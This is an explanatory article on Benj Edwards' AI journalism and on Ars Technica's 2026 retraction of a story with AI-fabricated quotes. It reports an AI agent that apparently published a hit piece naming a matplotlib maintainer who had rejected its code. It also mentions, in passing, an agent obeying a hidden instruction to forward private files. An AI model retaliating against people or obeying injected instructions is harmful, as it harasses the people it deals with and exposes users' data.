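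Their argument also gives next-word prediction less importance than his article did. The proof applies to any model that learns the patterns of a body of text, however it produces its sentences. From a statistical point of view, they find generating one word at a time no more significant than the fact that people speak that way. The "Mary had a" example still describes well how GPT-3 writes, but it is less useful for explaining why GPT-3 gets things wrong.

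Gap-filling doesn't cover every error either. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves "confabulation" for wrong answers that nothing short of retraining the model would fix, often because the training data lacked the information. It uses "semantic illusion" for errors a model makes despite having the knowledge. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two", though they know it was Noah. This research therefore uses Edwards' word, but for only some of the errors he applied it to.

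The evidence also fits poorly with the term "bullshitting." Larger models can estimate fairly well how likely their answers are to be right, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*. Bergstrom and Ogbunu had written that the models don't know whether their output is true. It now seems that a model can contain useful information about its own uncertainty, but that training does too little to reward expressing it.

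### "Intelligence without agency"

In August 2025 Edwards described LLMs as "intelligence without agency" and as *vox sine persona*, a voice without a person. He wrote that the voice came "from no one at all", not even from many people collectively. This broadened his 2023 complaint that Microsoft let people think Bing Chat had feelings.

Six months later, three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), argued that an LLM learns to simulate many characters in the first stage of training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, anyone who talks to the chatbot is dealing with something like a character in a story. They draw on evidence from models' behavior and internal workings, and they recommend reasoning about the Assistant's psychology in human terms. This sounds like the opposite of Edwards' view, since his phrase discourages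 such reasoning.

The two views are more compatible than they seem. A character in a novel has steady traits, and readers can often predict what she will do, although she doesn't exist. Marks and colleagues can likewise be right about the chatbot's character while Edwards is right that there is nobody behind it. His Latin fits his point poorly, because *persona* originally meant an actor's mask, which is close to what Marks and colleagues describe. "No one at all" also leaves out the useful idea of a character. Many people got the same touchy, vindictive replies from Bing Chat, and those replies are easier to understand as coming from a character that Microsoft hadn't meant to create.

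Edwards' phrase "without agency" has held up less well. In June 2024, he reported on Zoom chief executive Eric Yuan's plan for AI "digital twins" that would attend meetings in people's place. Willison told Edwards that LLMs were "terrible tools for delegating decision making to". People have delegated to them anyway, and by late 2026 AI agents often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, choosing the steps themselves. These systems have agency in the sense of acting toward a goal. Edwards may still be right if agency means having goals of one's own, and Marks and colleagues leave open whether a model has any source of agency apart from the Assistant. The first sense matters more in practice, because an agent that obeys a hidden instruction to forward private files does the same damage whether or not it has goals of its own.

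### What he thought LLMs were good for

Edwards, often a critic of AI, also saw uses for it. In July 2024 he argued that much of knowledge consists of translating ideas between fields, and that LLMs could help remove the barriers between them. He expected humans to make the breakthroughs, with LLMs helping them see connections. He underestimated AI systems in mathematics, where they have since made discoveries of their own.

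He added that LLMs were strongest with information the user provides, and summarized this as "Bring your own data!" The advice follows from his theory of confabulation, because a model with the relevant document in its prompt has fewer gaps to fill. It can still get the document wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three, even though the question contained the word, which has one D. Users still have to check the result against the original, especially quotations, as Edwards' later publication of AI-made ones showed.

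In March 2025 Edwards wrote about vibe coding, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's name for programming without really reading the code. The user describes what they want, accepts whatever code the model writes, and pastes any error messages back in until the program works. Edwards asked in his headline whether the future of software development would "run on vibes". Willison told him that he enjoyed vibe coding and recommended it for experiments and prototypes, but that most professional work consists of changing existing systems, which requires somebody to understand the code. He also warned that prototypes that work well enough tend to end up in real use. By his definition, a programmer who has reviewed, tested and understood every line isn't vibe coding, even if an LLM wrote the whole program.

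## Reception and the retraction of February 2026

Before 2026, people mostly judged Edwards' AI reporting one article at a time. Willison did so most often, tagging 17 posts on his blog with Edwards' name between February 2023 and August 2025. On 18 November 2023, the day after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, he called Edwards' overview "the best condensed summary I've seen yet". He was praising Edwards for pulling scattered facts together quickly, not for finding new ones.

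Willison had helped review one of the articles, and six of the 17 posts link to stories that quoted him, so he wasn't a detached judge. He didn't mention any involvement in the Altman overview, so his praise for it carries more weight than most of the other compliments.

Edwards' website lists other favorable coverage, including Futurism's 2023 defense of his Bing reporting and a 2024 article that called his Fast Company piece "a touchstone for the AI deepfake age". He chose the entries himself, so the list is unlikely to include his critics' views.

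Readers disagreed about Edwards in an online discussion of the retraction. One called him far too enthusiastic about AI and had stopped following him long before. Another thought his writing was generally good and pointed to a recent story on attempts to copy Google's Gemini model by collecting its answers. Edwards had explained an earlier case of the same technique, which this reader doubted many other journalists would have known about. Both opinions are anonymous and came after the retraction had given people a reason to take sides. The complaint about enthusiasm is also hard to reconcile with his attacks on Microsoft over Bing Chat.

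### An article about an AI agent

Scott Shambaugh is an engineer in the Denver area and a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account called MJ Rathbun on the code-sharing site GitHub submitted a change meant to make matplotlib faster. The account appeared to belong to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, new software that lets an LLM act online.

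Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he rejected the change because Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and because he had written up this task, including the solution, so that a beginner could learn by doing it.

A post then appeared on the agent's website accusing Shambaugh by name of "gatekeeping". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* concluded that public information didn't show whether the agent had acted alone or a human was pretending to be an AI. Shambaugh was sure that a machine had written the text but accepted that someone might have told it to retaliate. He thought this made little difference, because one person with a hundred such agents could harass thousands of people.

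Ars covered the dispute on Friday, 13 February, in an article by Edwards and Kyle Orland, the site's senior gaming editor. Ars had not contacted Shambaugh. The article cited his blog and attributed to him several sentences he had never written, including a warning that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace" and a claim that inaccurate content "can become part of a persistent public record".

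An anonymous reader compared the article with its sources and reported that the quotations from GitHub were genuine and only those from the blog post were false. The invented sentences are blander than Shambaugh's own writing, where he calls the pace of AI development "neck-snapping", but they sound like things he might have said.

Ars Technica's own notice, quoted in MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* (2026), says the article was published at 2:40 pm and removed at 4:22 pm the same day, which means it was online for an hour and 42 minutes. 404 Media also says it was removed that Friday. A comment on Shambaugh's blog reproduces a forum message in which an Ars staff member said they had pulled the story and, since it was Friday afternoon, would probably have nothing to report until Monday. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) dates the removal to two days after publication,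 but it seems to have confused the removal with the editor's apology, which appeared on Sunday.

### Edwards' explanation

Edwards posted a statement on Bluesky on Sunday, shortly after the apology. He said management had told him not to comment until it did. Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reproduces the statement at length.

Edwards had been ill with COVID all week and had missed work on Monday and Tuesday. On Friday he was working from bed with a fever and very little sleep, adding material from Shambaugh's new blog post to a draft from the day before. He tried using an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to extract exact passages from the post and list them for his outline. According to Edwards, the tool didn't process the post because its description of harassment triggered a content restriction.

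He then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why and "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version of Shambaugh's words". The paraphrase went into his outline notes as a quotation and then into the article, and he never compared it with the original post.

Edwards said Orland had "no role in this error" and had trusted him to supply accurate quotes. He also said the two of them had written the article's text themselves. When he realized what had happened, he asked his boss to pull the piece because he was too sick to fix it.

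Edwards says he asked ChatGPT why the Claude tool had rejected a text, but he leaves out the most important step, which is how he came away with sentences he took for quotations. ChatGPT may have produced an unrequested summary that looked like a list of quotes. Or he may have asked it to do the job the Claude tool hadn't done, which would be a worse lapse than picking up a stray paraphrase.

Shambaugh had suggested a different cause before Edwards spoke. His blog blocks AI programs from collecting its text, so he guessed that the authors had asked ChatGPT or something similar for quotes and that it had made them up when it couldn't open the page. Techdirt's *Ars Technica Retracts Story Featuring Fake Quotes Made Up By AI* mixed the two accounts, attributing Claude's failure to the block rather than to the content restriction Edwards had described.

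If Shambaugh guessed right, the error was confabulation in Edwards' sense. If Edwards remembered correctly, he had followed his own advice to give a model the relevant data, but still ended up with different words from the real ones he gave ChatGPT. His account is better evidence because Shambaugh was openly guessing, but Edwards had a fever at the time and an interest in how the story sounded. Only a log of the conversation could settle the matter. In his apology, Edwards called the error an "AI hallucination", a term he had argued against since 2023.

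### Checks that would have caught the error

Anyone could have caught the false quotations in a minute or two by searching the blog post for each one, since none of them was there. This required no knowledge of AI, and Edwards could have done it when he put the quotations in his notes or when he finished the draft. Luke Plunkett, who wrote Aftermath's article, pointed out that the post was only a couple of pages long and in plain English, so Edwards could also have reread it and copied the passages by hand. Keeping AI output and source text in separate files would have made him less likely to mistake a paraphrase for a quotation.

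Orland or an editor could have run the same search. Co-authors normally trust each other's quotes, as Orland did, so a second check is likely only if it is somebody's job. Ars hasn't said whether an editor compared the article with the post. In Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes*, the blogger Nick Heer asked whether Ars had any process for doing so.

A call to Shambaugh might also have worked if Edwards had read him the quotes. Shambaugh was talking to several reporters at the time but didn't answer 404 Media, so Ars might not have reached him that afternoon. A simple program could also compare every quotation with the page it supposedly came from. That would have worked here, though it wouldn't work for interviews without a transcript.

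### The apology and the dismissal

Ken Fisher, Ars's editor-in-chief, published his apology to readers and to Shambaugh on 15 February. He called the quotations fabricated and their publication "a serious failure of our standards". Ars allowed AI-generated material only if the site labeled it clearly and presented it as a demonstration. "That rule is not optional, and it was not followed here," he wrote. Orland shared the note and said he had always followed the rule to the best of his knowledge.

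Fisher also reported that Ars had reviewed recent work and found no other problems, so this appeared to be "an isolated incident". He reached that conclusion within two days, over a weekend, and didn't say how many articles the site had checked or how. Still, none of the published criticism identifies a second false quotation. One anonymous commenter claimed that AI-detection software had flagged Edwards' Gemini story as machine-written. Another tried one of these detectors, which gave that story a 56% probability of being AI-generated and Fisher's apology 100%, so it is too unreliable to count as evidence against Edwards.

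On 27 February Aurich Lawson, Ars's creative director, closed the readers' comment thread on the affair. He wrote that the review was complete and "the appropriate internal steps have been taken", and promised a public guide to how Ars uses AI. He wouldn't discuss personnel decisions. By the next day, Edwards' biography on the site was in the past tense.

Harrison Dupré then reported in Futurism that Ars had dismissed Edwards, in an article titled *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. She had defended his Bing reporting three years earlier. She wrote that Futurism had confirmed the dismissal but didn't say how. Ars and Condé Nast didn't reply to her, and Edwards said he was unable to comment. Talking Biz News repeated the report on 3 March, and TheWrap also credited Futurism, so their coverage adds little evidence of the dismissal, and the change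 to his biography is better support.

Entry 1392 in the AI Incident Database lists Edwards and Ars as the deployers of the AI system involved in the case. The database had earlier listed his stories as reports of other people's incidents. An OECD monitor also logged the case, under the title *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), with a summary labeled "AI generated".

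### Whether Ars should have dismissed him

Jim Salter, a former Ars writer, argued in the site's comments that even an isolated case of this kind should be "an immediate firing offense". A reader reposted his remarks under Techdirt's *Ars Fires Reporter For Accidentally Using Fake AI Quotes* (2026). Salter worried about the message Ars would send its other writers if it carried on as though nothing had happened. He called the error recoverable and didn't think Edwards had ended his career. Plunkett objected that Edwards had used AI twice for a basic part of a journalist's job. The blogger Michael Tsai had enjoyed Edwards' work for years and often linked to it, but in *Ars Technica's AI-Fabricated Quotes* (2026) he still considered the error "a very serious offense".

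Others thought the dismissal let the employer off too lightly. Tsai quoted a commenter who compared the case to an industrial accident, saying that newsrooms had cut the fact-checkers and copy editors who would have caught the mistake, added a new source of error, and then punished the individual. Tsai replied that the cuts began long before AI, and that readers trust many publications more than their checking deserves.

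Techdirt blamed the working conditions of online journalists, arguing that they have to meet unrealistic output schedules for very little pay. The evidence that this applied to Edwards is mixed. One or two posts a day is a heavy load for a reporter. But he had told his blog's readers in 2023 that Ars gave him a full-time living and health benefits, and he had already missed two days that week. He wrote that he should have taken a sick day on Friday too, and didn't say that anyone had refused him one.

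Edwards' illness is a good explanation for failing to check the quotes, but a weaker one for using an experimental AI tool to collect them, which he might have done in good health too. Heer asked whether this was the first time or part of a habit. Edwards said he "decided to try" the tool, which suggests it was the first time, but he didn't say so directly. He also had less excuse than most reporters, since his best-known AI article explained why chatbots make things up.

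Salter was right about how serious the error was, because readers rely on quotation marks to show that the words are the speaker's own. Dismissal was a defensible response, but it did nothing to catch the next false quotation, whoever wrote it. Other newsrooms were vulnerable too. On 14 April 2026, the New York Times attributed remarks to Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, that came from an AI-generated summary of his views. According to the paper's 1 May correction, which Tsai added to his post, AI had presented the summary as a quotation.

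### The deleted article

Ars removed the whole article and its reader comments. The link led to an error page when 404 Media tried it on Sunday. Ars later put a short notice at that address giving the headline and the times of publication and removal. MediaPost dates the notice to Friday, but the error page 404 Media found on Sunday suggests it went up later.

Plunkett wrote that publications normally correct an inaccurate story and leave it up. Salter called the removal a "panic delete" and cited academic publishing guidelines to argue that the original text should stay available with its errors marked. Another Techdirt commenter thought it was absurd to expect a site to keep a falsified article online. MediaPost considered Ars's behavior honorable. Techdirt praised the site for being "up front", in contrast to a future in which outlets simply delete such articles and forget about them,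 although Ars had also deleted its article and only later admitted why.

Ars was right to take the article down quickly, because it attributed false statements to a real person and Edwards, one of its authors, asked for its removal. The site should then have put back a marked copy. Edwards himself had warned in 2020 that missing web pages make the historical record easier to falsify. Neither the notice nor Fisher's apology identifies the false sentences, so anyone who read the article that Friday has to look for them on Shambaugh's blog or in an archived copy. The New York Times took 17 days to correct its article, but it kept the page online, replaced the false quotes with real ones and explained the error.

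Fisher's silence about who was responsible also kept readers from knowing, until Edwards was allowed to speak, that Orland hadn't supplied the quotes. MediaPost approved of Fisher not blaming anyone on the staff, but Plunkett thought that by citing the rules, Fisher was implicating both authors.

### The published AI policy

Ars published the guide it had promised. The guide bars reporters from using AI to "generate, extract, or summarize" anything they attribute to a named source, according to zdw's summary, *Ars Technica's Newsroom AI Policy*. Reporters must take such material directly from interviews, transcripts or documents, and may not describe a document as reviewed unless they have examined it themselves. Random Chaos' *Ars Technica publishes its newsroom AI policy* adds that they must tell editors about any use of AI in their reporting and that the author remains fully responsible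 for the result.

The rule that Fisher quoted in February was about publishing AI-generated material. As worded, Edwards broke it when the false quotes appeared in the article, but not necessarily when he used the Claude tool. The new policy would have ruled out his plan from the start, because the word "extract" covers what he said he was trying to do with the tool.

Readers who quoted the policy noted that it still allows approved AI tools for research, such as searching large collections of documents, if reporters verify the output. One reader thought this was contradictory, because a check thorough enough to catch every error would take longer than reading the material. That is true of a two-page blog post, but not of thousands of pages, where a tool can find a passage that a reporter then reads in the original.

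Heer had instead wanted publications to confirm their facts whatever tools a reporter had used. He thought a ban on language models would be hard to maintain as they became part of ordinary spelling and grammar checkers. Requiring reporters to tell editors about AI use partly meets his request, because editors then know to look more closely. But it depends on the reporter being candid and alert, and neither summary of the policy mentions anyone else comparing quotations with their sources.

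### Edwards after Ars

Edwards' Bluesky statement appears to be his only detailed public account of the error. He was blogging again by November 2026, when he published *Apple II Agent* (Edwards, 2026). The post describes a project that lets someone using a 1980s Apple II computer ask Anthropic's Claude Opus for a program and have it appear on the machine. He had also been using AI to make new versions of old Nintendo games. He didn't mention the retraction in the post.

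The Apple II project tests each program in an emulator, software that imitates the old computer, before loading it onto the real one. Tsai had written in March that people can at least run and test the code an AI produces, but can't as easily trace a number it puts in a table.
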